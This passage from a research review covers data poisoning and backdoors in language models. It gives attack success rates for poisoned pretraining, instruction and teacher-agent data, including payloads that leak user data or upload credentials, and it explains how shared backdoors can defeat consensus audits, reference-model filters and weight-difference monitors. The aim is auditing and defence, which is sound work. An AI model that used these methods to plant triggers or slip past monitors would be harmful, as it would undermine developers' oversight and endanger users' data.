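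Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They fitted the results with the formula

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives an ASR of 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. With 50, both are about 86%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the general shape matters more than the exact values. They saw similar behaviour in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A backdoor that made it answer in German passed an ASR of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples,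 for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

In a further experiment, Souly and colleagues gave partly trained versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Continued pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly. It also made the model less likely to react to strings that resembled the trigger, so a backdoor planted early in pretraining may be harder to find by chance once pretraining ends.

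Clean fine-tuning was much more effective. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples then brought the ASR close to zero. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the ASR to nearly zero in Pythia, and 100 examples were enough to bring it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. This test favours the defender, though, because the training directly discourages the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload can't choose such examples on purpose.

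The 250-document figure also comes from a very simple payload, and Souly and colleagues measured it before any post-training. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents with their download command in five runs covering all three model sizes, and the finished agents never produced the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, a 4B agent produced it within 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8%. Each rate comes from a single run, so the difference is probably noise. The high success rates in the table required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents.

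These numbers imply very different amounts of work for an attacker who posts poisoned comments. If 4% of comments survive, 250 poisoned documents take about 6,300 comments, which one person with simple software could post. Half a million take about 13 million comments, which is a large spam campaign. Even the smaller estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because Graf and colleagues' comments averaged under 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and consisted partly of gibberish, which quality filters are designed to remove.

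It's also unclear what the larger attack would need at the scale of current commercial models. Hu and colleagues tested nothing above 4 billion parameters or 100 billion tokens. For a corpus a hundred times larger, half a million poisoned documents might still be enough if success depends on their number, but the attacker would need about 50 million if it depends on their share of the corpus. They found that success rises with model size at a fixed share of 0.1%, but this leaves open whether number or share matters. They also did not test the mid-training phase that many developers now add.

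### What models trained on the same text have in common

The same poison works in separate training runs, so the models in a consensus reference can all share a backdoor even if they have only a corpus in common. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents gave every model the gibberish backdoor, whatever its size or random seed. An auditor who compared these models on a triggered prompt would find that they all wrote nonsense. The unpoisoned models in Hu and colleagues' study never produced the payload, so neither chance nor ordinary training explains the agreement.

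Two developers' models can learn the same backdoor even if the developers keep different poisoned pages. Suppose 10,000 poisoned pages reach each developer's filters. One developer's filters keep 5.5% of them, or 550, and the other's keep 3%, or 300. If 250 are enough, both models learn the backdoor, although the two sets may have only a few pages in common. A search for identical documents in the two corpora could therefore understate the risk.

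How closely the models agree depends on the payload. Hu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how a consensus test would perform, although they did not run one. After post-training, the three 4B models produced the payload on about 37%, 54% and 62% of single attempts with the ordinary trigger. If the strongest model is the suspect and the other two are the references, its rate is about 16 percentage points above their mean, compared with 62 points above clean references, so sharing the corpus hides about three quarters of the difference.

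At 1.7B parameters, using reference models that share the backdoor hides very little of it. The three models produced the payload on about 1.5%, 5.5% and 25.7% of attempts. The highest rate is 22 percentage points above the mean of the other two, almost as large as its 26-point difference from a clean model. A reference of a different size can also help. On average, the 4B models produced the payload on 50.9% of attempts and the 0.6B models on 0.7%, so a 0.6B model is nearly as good a reference for a 4B model as a clean one, even though it was trained on the same kind of poison. This would not work for the gibberish backdoor, which models of every size learned about equally well.

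Sharing a corpus undermines the comparison between models less than sharing an ancestor does, at least when the backdoor is hard to learn. Models trained separately on the same poisoned text can learn stronger or weaker versions of the backdoor, while descendants of one poisoned model all start with the same version. The auditor still has to try a prompt containing the trigger to see the difference, because comparing weights requires a common starting point.

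Within each study, the models shared an architecture family and a training recipe. Zhang and colleagues used the OLMo design and Hu and colleagues used Qwen3, so poisoning works in more than one kind of model. But neither group tested the situation an auditor would face, in which developers with different filters, architectures and post-training all use the same poisoned corpus. Those developers' models would probably agree less closely than models that differ only in their seed.

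### The same web text in released models

Outside the laboratory, there is good evidence that models from different companies learn the same odd things from the web. One example is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell and colleagues traced it to two papers from the 1950s, where a scanning error joined words from neighbouring columns. It later turned up in papers from Iran, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

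Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets of the original papers and looked at how the models continued them. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* suggests Common Crawl could also explain the phrase in Claude, since many AI companies train on the archive.

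An auditor who used Claude 3.5 as the reference for GPT-4o would see both models complete the phrase the same way and find nothing unusual. Using GPT-2 as the reference would reveal the error, because GPT-2's training data apparently didn't contain it.

Stronger evidence comes from a string that no model could plausibly invent. The makers of BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, put a unique sequence of characters in their files and asked developers to leave any file containing it out of training data. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, two older Claude models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro have all reproduced the sequence. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 does so reliably. One party's text has thus ended up in the weights of models from at least three companies, despite that request.

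This inference holds only if the model produced the string from memory. Many chat products can search the web, and a string that the model looked up is not evidence about its training. Similarly, several assistants may repeat a planted false claim because their searches found the same page, even if the models share no backdoor. An auditor needs to turn off search and other tools before treating agreement as evidence about what the models learned.

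Shared errors can also be harder to trace than a unique string. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined software package names that eight models from the OLMo, Llama and GPT families had made up. In one case, about 72% of the invented names appeared in pretraining corpora. But only OLMo's developers had disclosed their training data, so for the other models a match shows that the name was on the web but doesn't establish that the model learned it there.

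The closest case to a malicious attack occurred in November 2024, when a user asked ChatGPT for a cryptocurrency trading script. The script sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam website, and the user lost about $2,500. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) report in *Scam2Prompt* that the scammers had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

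Chen and colleagues then tested how common this is without live search. They used the text of known scam sites to write ordinary programming requests, and checked the web addresses in the code that models produced. Across four models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. All four models produced a malicious address for 1,377 of the requests. When they gave those requests to seven newer models, the share of responses with a malicious address ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek's model.

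Those last figures come from a deliberately hard test, not normal use. About a quarter of the requests mentioned a scam address or domain, which could have prompted the model to repeat it, but excluding those requests barely changes the range (13.8% to 48.8%). A more serious doubt is that the models may have guessed the addresses rather than learned them, since scammers often register names that sound official. Chen and colleagues treat the results as evidence of contaminated training data, but they do not show that different models gave the same address, which would have been more direct evidence of a common source.

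A vote among the four original models would have failed on all 1,377 requests, because all four had produced malicious code for each one. McDanel proposes scoring each program by the probability the other models assign to it. That might do no better, since a scam address is only a few tokens long and the other models may assign a fairly high probability to a similar one. Checking each address against a list of known scams works better here, because the list doesn't depend on what the models learned.

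None of these cases is a malicious backdoor common to several developers' models. The scam addresses come closest, since criminals planted the text on purpose, but they appear in answers to ordinary requests and need no secret trigger. The lack of a clearer case among them is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. In each case, researchers already had something to look for: a strange phrase, a published string or a list of scam sites. They wouldn't have that if the trigger were secret.

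## Instruction datasets and generated training data used by many developers

Two models can share a backdoor even if their developers started from different base models pretrained on different text. Good examples for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation are expensive to write, so developers often download the same public collections. If one collection contains a backdoor, every model trained on it may learn that backdoor.

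This would mislead an auditor who picked references for their different ancestry. The suspect model's own base model is still clean in this case, though, so comparing the two should reveal the backdoor, as it usually did for Petrowitsch and colleagues. But the auditor needs access to that base model, and some developers release only the finished model or offer only a paid service.

### One poisoned dataset, many models

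In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues studied this risk by fine-tuning T5, an older Google language model, on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection open to submissions from anyone. In one experiment they used ten datasets of about 500 examples each and spread 100 poisoned examples over five of them. The trigger was "James Bond" and the payload was a positive classification. When they inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks the model had not been trained on, the three-billion-parameter version misclassified 92.8% of them as positive.

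To choose the poisoned examples, they scored each candidate text x by

φ(x) = Norm(number of times the trigger appears in x) − Norm(p(positive | x)),

where Norm rescales a quantity to run from 0 to 1, and p is the probability that a model of the attacker's own gives to a positive verdict. The score favours texts that mention the trigger often and look very negative, and labelling such texts "positive" creates a strong association. The attacker never needs the victim's weights, so the same examples can work against several developers. The attack also worked, less well, when every label was correct. With 100 examples of that kind the error rate was 55.6%, and a person checking the labels would have found nothing wrong.

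All of these models were versions of T5, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with unrelated base models. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models, fine-tuning 12 open models from five families on 1,000 clean examples plus 10 poisoned ones. The trigger is a kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and the payload is the mention of a chosen year, animal, place or name. In its most vulnerable configuration, every model but one had an attack success rate above 70%. Averaged over all models, the payload appeared in under 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

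The most vulnerable configuration differs between models, so those figures overstate how closely the models would agree. The average attack success rate over the same 16 configurations ranged from 25.9% for Mistral-7B to 52.2% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A consensus reference drawn from these models would therefore hide much of the payload, but probably not all.

### When the benchmark comes from the same source

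Developers also choose training data because it raises their scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned data that does raise them. They used three tasks:

| Task | Trigger | Payload | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Answer labels written "(A)" instead of "A." | Choosing option A | 5% |
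| Sentiment of tweets | Text about AI | "Negative" | 10% |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | Self-harm prevention or overdose safety | Refusing to answer | 2% |

The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen and a Gemma model on each task in five scenarios, which differ in whether the attacker controls the training set, the benchmark or both, and in how the developer uses that data. In all 30 combinations of model, task and scenario, the benchmark score rose and the attack success rate was between 82.3% and 100%.

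The best evidence that unrelated base models agree comes from the simplest scenario, in which the training set is poisoned and the benchmark is untouched. On the multiple-choice task, the ASR was 95.8% for Qwen and 100% for Gemma. If Gemma were the suspect and Qwen the only reference, the two would differ by about four percentage points on triggered questions and by less than one on the tweets. Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once, but the gaps are so small that repeated runs would probably not change the conclusion.

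Preference data transferred the backdoor much less well. Wu and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to two other models, with 10% of the pairs poisoned to favour answers that criticise AI. The ASR rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models had nevertheless learned the preference. For each poisoned pair, the researchers computed

m(x) = log p(preferred answer | x) − log p(rejected answer | x).

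The share of pairs with a positive m(x) rose from 6.5% to 98.7% in Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% in Qwen. This training rewards a model for making one answer more likely than the other, even if both remain unlikely. The models therefore rarely wrote the payload on new prompts, and they also agreed less. With Pythia as the suspect, a poisoned Qwen reference still leaves a gap of 23 points, compared with 29 for a clean one. The task may explain part of the difference from supervised fine-tuning, since inserting an opinion into free text is harder than choosing a label.

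A benchmark score is the usual evidence that a training set is good, but it loses its value when the same party supplies both the training set and the benchmark. Wu and colleagues tested a scenario in which the attacker controls both. They worded the instruction for multiple-choice questions in four ways and matched each wording to a position of the correct answer. The clean training examples and the benchmark both followed this rule, so a model could learn to find the answer from the instruction alone. Qwen's score rose from 62.8% to 99.2%, whereas training on poisoned data without this shortcut had raised it only from 61.3% to 63.6% on the unmodified benchmark. The attack success rate was also 99.2%, but the benchmark could not reveal the backdoor because none of its questions contained the trigger.

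A careful developer would distrust a small model that scores 99% on MMLU. The same trick raised Qwen's score on the sensitive questions from 56.4% to 86.2%, which is a more believable result.

An attacker can also put the payload into the benchmark's answer key, so that a clean model loses marks for answering correctly. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 61.3% on the clean multiple-choice test and 58.7% on the poisoned one, so an auditor who relied on the poisoned test would rank a clean reference too low. The backdoor can also survive if a developer trains on a paraphrased version of such a test. When three commercial language models paraphrased the questions, they removed every rare-word trigger but kept the "(A)" format in every question and the AI topic in more than 99.5%. Even after paraphrasing and filtering out near copies of the test, the attack success rate was at least 90.3%.

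Looking for unusual training examples gives mixed results. Wan and colleagues trained a model for two epochs, ranked the examples by loss (how badly the model predicts the given answer) and found half of the poison in the 6.3% with the highest loss. Removing those examples and retraining cut the error rate from 92.8% to 35.2%. Wu and colleagues also ranked examples after two epochs, but their poisoned answers had lower loss than almost all clean ones. Wan's 2023 filter would have kept nearly all of this poison. A developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to remove the high-loss or the low-loss examples.

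### Training data collected by a teacher agent

Developers increasingly train small models on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. For agents, this output is traces, or records of what the teacher saw and did at each step of a task. An attacker can poison the traces by planting text where the teacher will read it, without editing the dataset.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this in two settings. In τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with software tools, they added an instruction to the text that one tool returned. In WebArena, which simulates websites, they hid an instruction in the pages. Both instructions told the teacher model to send private user information to an outside server. Whenever the teacher obeyed, the trace recorded both the instruction and the leak, and a student model trained on the traces learned to associate the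 instruction with the leak.

| Setting | Student model | Poisoned traces | ASR before training | ASR after training | Task success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | Qwen 2.5 7B | 200 (5%) | 17% | 100% | 22.6% → 43.8% |
| WebArena | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,242 (2.3%) | 41% | 91.65% | 0.6% → 16.3% |

The first ASR column matters because the trigger is the planted instruction itself, and some models obey such instructions without any poisoning, a weakness known as prompt injection. The training made this existing weakness far more reliable to exploit, which differs from a backdoor with an innocent-looking trigger. The rise in task success also gives a developer a good reason to keep the data.

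The WebArena traces had passed two automatic checks before training, one that assigned each trace a goal and one that judged whether the trace made sense. Both checks used the Llama model that also served as the teacher. Of four specialised safety filters, the best caught 69.3% of the poisoned web traces with no false alarms, but only 9.7% of those in τ-Bench. Even on the web data, it would have left 372 poisoned traces, and in a related experiment 225 were enough for the attack to start working.

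Both the trigger and the harmful action are in the text of the traces that Boisvert and colleagues studied, so any model that can learn from the traces can learn to connect the two. If two companies buy the same traces, or send their own teacher models to the same compromised website, their agents may leak data in the same situation. Boisvert and colleagues did not give the same traces to several student models, so they did not directly measure whether the students would behave alike.

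Each company's own later training may not remove the shared backdoor either. In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues put poisoned examples directly into the τ-Bench data, then trained the agent on clean tasks with reinforcement learning. Task success rose by about ten points, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The reward depended only on completing the task, which an agent can do while leaking data.

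### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher instructed to love cats continues lists of random numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists then often names the cat as its favourite animal.

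The effect mostly requires the teacher and the student to share a base model. For example, Cloud and colleagues found that an owl preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) later trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama model had not named the cat in any of 1,000 answers, so the effect across base models is small but probably real.

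*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's activations, and that shifting a student's activations in that direction helps it predict the teacher's output. This works best when the direction and the text come from the same model. Another model represents the trait differently, so training it on the same text instills the trait less reliably.

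Generated training data can also pass a backdoor from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 of the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The rate for female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three runs, compared with 95.5% for the teachers.

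These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which public datasets rarely include. With ordinary text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. They tested transfer to a different base model only with another trait, skill at counting letters. A Nemotron student of a Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, the same as its controls, although it could reach 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

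The training method also matters. Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning only with LoRA and concluded that it is a by-product of that method. Feng and colleagues disagree, because full fine-tuning also passed on animal preferences when they used up to a million lists. But full fine-tuning did not transfer the French backdoor at any learning rate they tried. The effect can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt it had trained with and 12.9% with an empty one, close to the original 8.9%. An auditor who leaves out the system prompt could miss the trait.

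The need for a shared base helps auditors. If two developers tune the same base on the same number lists, their models may share the hidden trait, but a reference from another family trained on those lists would barely have it. By contrast, a reference with a different base gives little protection when an instruction dataset is openly poisoned.

That protection weakens when the teacher writes ordinary prose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model with a hidden preference answer everyday instructions, then removed the answers that revealed it. Students from several other model families still picked up the preference, and in one version they showed it mainly when a related topic appeared in the prompt. When the same teacher preferred Ronald Reagan, the attack success rate was 96% for a Qwen student, 74% for a Llama student and 6% for a newer Gemma student.

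Feng and colleagues think the prose still contained traces of its subject. In a dataset meant to favour Catholicism, they found that a second AI judge rejected about half of the answers containing words such as "grace" and "reverence", but only 2% of the others. Such words have much the same meaning across models, which would explain why the preference transfers between model families while a preference hidden in numbers mostly doesn't.

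### Filtering the data with a reference model

Filtering training data with a reference model is easier in one respect than auditing a finished model. The poisoned examples already contain the trigger, so nobody has to guess it. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* describes one such filter, RFTC.

RFTC gives each training input to a small reference model and compares the reference's answer with the one in the dataset. It splits the dataset's answer into sentences y₁, …, yₘ and computes

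conf = minⱼ P₂(yⱼ, y_ref),

where P₂ is the percentage of adjacent word pairs in a sentence that also occur in the reference's answer y_ref. An example with a score below 10 is suspicious. This step alone also flags 11% to 15% of the clean examples in most of the translation tests, since two good translations can use different words. RFTC therefore groups the suspicious answers by their vocabulary. Poisoned answers repeat the same payload and form tight groups, so it returns the most scattered group to the dataset and discards the rest.

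On two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, RFTC removed about 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples and almost no clean ones. Models trained on the filtered data had an attack success rate of zero, compared with 80% to 99% without the filter.

These results depend on the same attacker not having compromised the reference. Suppose a poisoned example translates a Chinese sentence containing the trigger as "The meeting starts at ten. Get out of my way!" A clean reference answers "The meeting begins at ten." The first sentence shares two of its four word pairs with that answer and scores 50, while the second shares none and scores 0. The minimum is 0, so RFTC flags the example.

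If the reference has learned the same backdoor, it responds to the trigger in the input with "The meeting begins at ten. Get out of my way!" The second sentence then scores 100 and the minimum rises to 50, so the example passes as clean. The grouping step can't correct the mistake, because it only examines examples the reference has already flagged.

A partly contaminated reference model can also let through enough poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. If it produces the payload for half of 500 poisoned examples, about 250 pass the filter, which is more than Souly and colleagues needed when fine-tuning.

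The RFTC experiments included reference models with a backdoor, but its payload was different from the one in the dataset. The filter worked just as well, as expected, because a reference model that outputs another attacker's sentence still differs from the poisoned answer. *CleanGen* also does not test pairs of models with the same backdoor, on the grounds that one attacker cannot have compromised both.

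Public datasets make that assumption doubtful. RFTC's reference for translation was a small public model trained on OPUS-100, a public collection of translated sentences. An attacker who poisoned both OPUS-100 and the new dataset could have defeated the filter without access to either model.

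## Popular base models that were already backdoored

A developer who writes every training example by hand can still end up with a backdoored model, because the base model may already have the backdoor. If the backdoor comes from a poisoned instruction dataset, an auditor can usually find it by comparing the suspect model with its base. That comparison fails if the base has the backdoor too, and every other model built on that base may also have it.

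### How many models share a base

In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a family tree of the models on Hugging Face as of February 3, 2026, using the parent models that uploaders declare. Of about 2.56 million models, 750,495 had a usable link to a parent. After cleaning, the tree included 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters (small add-on modules trained while the base stays frozen), 124,908 quantised copies (the same weights stored at lower precision) and 14,455 merges.

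Most models have few or no descendants, but a small minority have a great many. The largest connected group contains 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the tree, though they don't all share one ancestor. The group includes both BERT and GPT-2, which different companies trained separately, and a single merge is enough to connect two families. One compromised base would therefore reach less than 43.7% of the tree.

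Alibaba's Qwen models are now the most used bases. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that 69% of the fine-tunes and other adaptations uploaded in February 2026 were built on Qwen, up from 1% two years earlier, while Meta's share fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. The report counted only models with more than five downloads that descend from about 1,500 prominent language models, and left out copies repackaged for home computers.

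At that share, an auditor who picked five of the month's new models at random as references would have an 82% chance of getting at least three based on Qwen. A median or majority vote fails once most of the references carry the backdoor.

Qwen is a family of many models, however, and a backdoor in one needn't be in the others. An undated table on Hugging Face lists 134,553 Qwen derivatives across 271 base models, compared with 74,703 derivatives for Google and 38,818 for Meta. By August 2026 the Qwen figure was 151,448, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's count, reported by Fortune (2026), is over 300,000, so the total depends heavily on what one counts as a derivative. These figures show how far a backdoor would spread, but they aren't evidence that any Qwen model has one.

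### How a base passes on its backdoor

Let the base model's weights be c + b, where c is the clean weights and b is the change that installs the backdoor. Training an adapter leaves these weights frozen, so all of b remains and the adapter can at most counteract it. Quantisation rounds the weights but is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Full fine-tuning starts with all of b but can change it.

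Merging several fine-tunes of a backdoored base averages weights that all contain b. If three parents retain 90%, 60% and 30% of b, the merged model contains 60%. Merging dilutes a backdoor when some of the parents are clean, as in the experiments of Arora and colleagues. But weight averaging normally requires parents fine-tuned from the same base, and if that base was compromised, every parent started with the backdoor. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Wei and colleagues counted merges but did not test what the merged models inherit.

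A backdoor can also pass from one company's models to another's this way. Wei and colleagues trace Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, itself a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, and to an image model from Google. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the coding company Cursor built its commercial Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. An auditor who chose reference models from different companies could therefore easily pick closely related ones.

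### How much survives clean training

A compromised base model is a problem for the models built on it only if the backdoor survives their training. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) gave early evidence that a backdoor can, finding that backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code stayed active through safety training.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this for agents that leak a user's private data when a trigger appears. They made compromised models by poisoning half of the training data for τ-Bench, the customer-service simulation, and a quarter of the data for WebArena, the simulated websites. They then trained these models further on clean data alone.

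For τ-Bench they trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Each set had 70 airline customer service examples, and the rest were general tool-use examples. The ASR stayed above 90% throughout. When they instead trained a LoRA adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean examples, the ASR was 100%. For WebArena they removed every poisoned example from the original dataset and trained on the rest, and the ASR was again 100%. Performance on ordinary tasks improved at first, so the developer would have seen the training work as intended.

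The τ-Bench test made it easy for the backdoor to survive. Boisvert and colleagues installed it with five passes through the data, then ran the full clean fine-tuning for two passes at a tenth of the learning rate. The WebArena result is more convincing because the clean training there used about the same learning rate as the poisoned training. In both settings, the initial poisoning was far heavier than a careful attacker would need.

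Other backdoors fade more after fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that depend on the length of the input and need no special words. One of their models reveals its system prompt once the input passes about 64 tokens. They planted this backdoor with coding data and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, which reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to about 40%. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy did not reveal the remaining backdoor.

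Zhan and colleagues used fuller post-training. Their models are coding agents, the trigger is a short comment in the code, and the payload is a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker. They trained the backdoored models on 5,000 clean records of coding work, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs. They also tested versions in which the attacker had strengthened the backdoor before release. Every ASR in the table comes from 100 triggered prompts.

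| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all of the backdoor removal happened during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Changes of one or two points are too small to interpret with 100 prompts. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance.

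These results are sensitive to how the data is split. In an earlier split of the same kind of data, the attacker's and developer's examples partly overlapped, and the ordinary backdoor kept an ASR of 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model after supervised fine-tuning.

The 30B attack was also easy to notice, because the backdoored model solved only 20 of 300 benchmark tasks, while the clean one solved 101. A base model that had lost so much ability would be unlikely to become popular. This comparison doesn't work for the two smaller models, because their clean versions solved none of the tasks.

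### Why some backdoors last

Zhan and colleagues explain the differences by looking at a single step of clean training. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the payload on triggered inputs. A clean step with learning rate η changes it approximately to

L_after ≈ L_before − η (g_b · g_c),

where g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c is the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the step leaves the backdoor roughly as it was. If they agree, ordinary training makes the backdoor stronger.

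Fine-tuning on clean data therefore removes a backdoor only to the extent that it happens to raise the backdoor's loss. The initial loss also matters, since a backdoor that starts with a very low loss needs a larger increase before it stops working. When Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one backdoor with similar gradients, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. They caution that the formula describes one small training step and can't predict a whole run, and that their comparisons separate the two factors only approximately.

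This account may explain part of the gap between the studies, because Boisvert and colleagues' heavy poisoning probably produced very strong backdoors. The studies also differ in their triggers, tasks and amounts of clean training, so it is hard to attribute the gap to a single cause.

### What a comparison with the base contains

If the suspect's developer fine-tuned a compromised base and the backdoor survived unchanged, subtracting the base's weights from the suspect's cancels the backdoor, b, and leaves only u, the change the developer added. If u comes from training on airline customer service, the strongest directions in the difference will concern airlines and tool use. Better tools for analyzing the difference can't find the backdoor, because the difference doesn't contain b.

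When fine-tuning removes part of the backdoor, subtracting the reference model leaves a trace of the removal. If the suspect keeps a fraction r of b, the difference is u − (1 − r)b. With r = 0.6, it contains −0.4b, a reversed and weakened copy of the backdoor. An auditor could in principle notice that the developer's training had suppressed something odd. But a falling ASR doesn't show how large this trace is, because fine-tuning could make the payload rare by changing b only slightly, or by adding something elsewhere that overrides it. None of the three persistence studies looked for this trace.

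Comparing outputs can mislead in a similar way. On a triggered prompt, Zhan and colleagues' 7B base produced the payload 100% of the time and its fine-tuned descendant 20%. The gap is a large 80 percentage points, but it makes the suspect look safer than its reference, so an auditor who searches only for bad behaviour that fine-tuning added would not investigate further. Poison from web text can produce the opposite pattern. Hu and colleagues' base models rarely showed their backdoor until later training taught them to act as agents. In both cases, the auditor has to try a triggered prompt to see the gap.

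### Watch the Weights on a compromised base

Boisvert and colleagues ran Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, *Watch the Weights*, on their fine-tuned agents. It flags inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with the weight difference, using known clean data to set the normal range.

It flagged every triggered task in both settings, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks in τ-Bench and 100% of those in WebArena. Youden's J is therefore 0.03 for τ-Bench and 0 for WebArena, about the same as guessing. In Zhong and Raghunathan's own tests, the false-alarm rate was below 1.2%.

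Boisvert and colleagues attribute the failure to the calibration data rather than the tainted base. For τ-Bench, they set the normal range using 1,000 samples from the clean fine-tuning data, where general tool-use examples far outnumber airline ones, so legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal. For WebArena, they used 10,000 records from another dataset collected on the same simulated websites, but those didn't match well enough either.

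They also don't specify which checkpoint they subtracted, which affects how to interpret the result. If it was the original Qwen model from before the poisoning, the difference contained the backdoor, and the monitor failed even with a clean reference. If it was the compromised model, the difference contained mainly the clean fine-tuning. We would then expect the monitor to react to airline tasks whether or not they contained the trigger, which is roughly what happened. But poor calibration would produce the same pattern. Repeating the test with each checkpoint, and with calibration data that includes enough airline tasks, would distinguish the two explanations.

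The experiment is good evidence that this monitor is hard to use on agents. It provides very little evidence about whether a compromised base model hides a backdoor from the monitor, and the argument for that still depends on the algebra.

### Siblings that keep the backdoor unevenly

The algebra assumes that the backdoor is equally strong in the suspect and the reference. But clean training often removes part of a backdoor, and developers train their models differently. Two fine-tunes of the same base (siblings) might therefore keep the backdoor to different degrees, and an auditor might notice that they disagree even though neither is clean. This is the best objection to the claim that a shared base hides a backdoor.

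A result from Zhan and colleagues supports it. They took a 7B model with an attack success rate of 17% and continued its clean training in two copies. The copy trained further on the same data ended at 16%, while the copy trained on new data fell to 2%. Both figures come from the same 100 triggered prompts, and a gap that size is unlikely to be chance. However, the second copy also trained for longer (3,100 further steps, compared with 800), and its new data recorded failed attempts at tasks, whereas the old data recorded successful ones.

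The gap appears only on prompts that contain the trigger. In all 70 tests in this part of the study, no model produced the payload on any of the 100 matching prompts without the trigger. An auditor could therefore give both siblings many ordinary coding tasks and find no sign of the backdoor.

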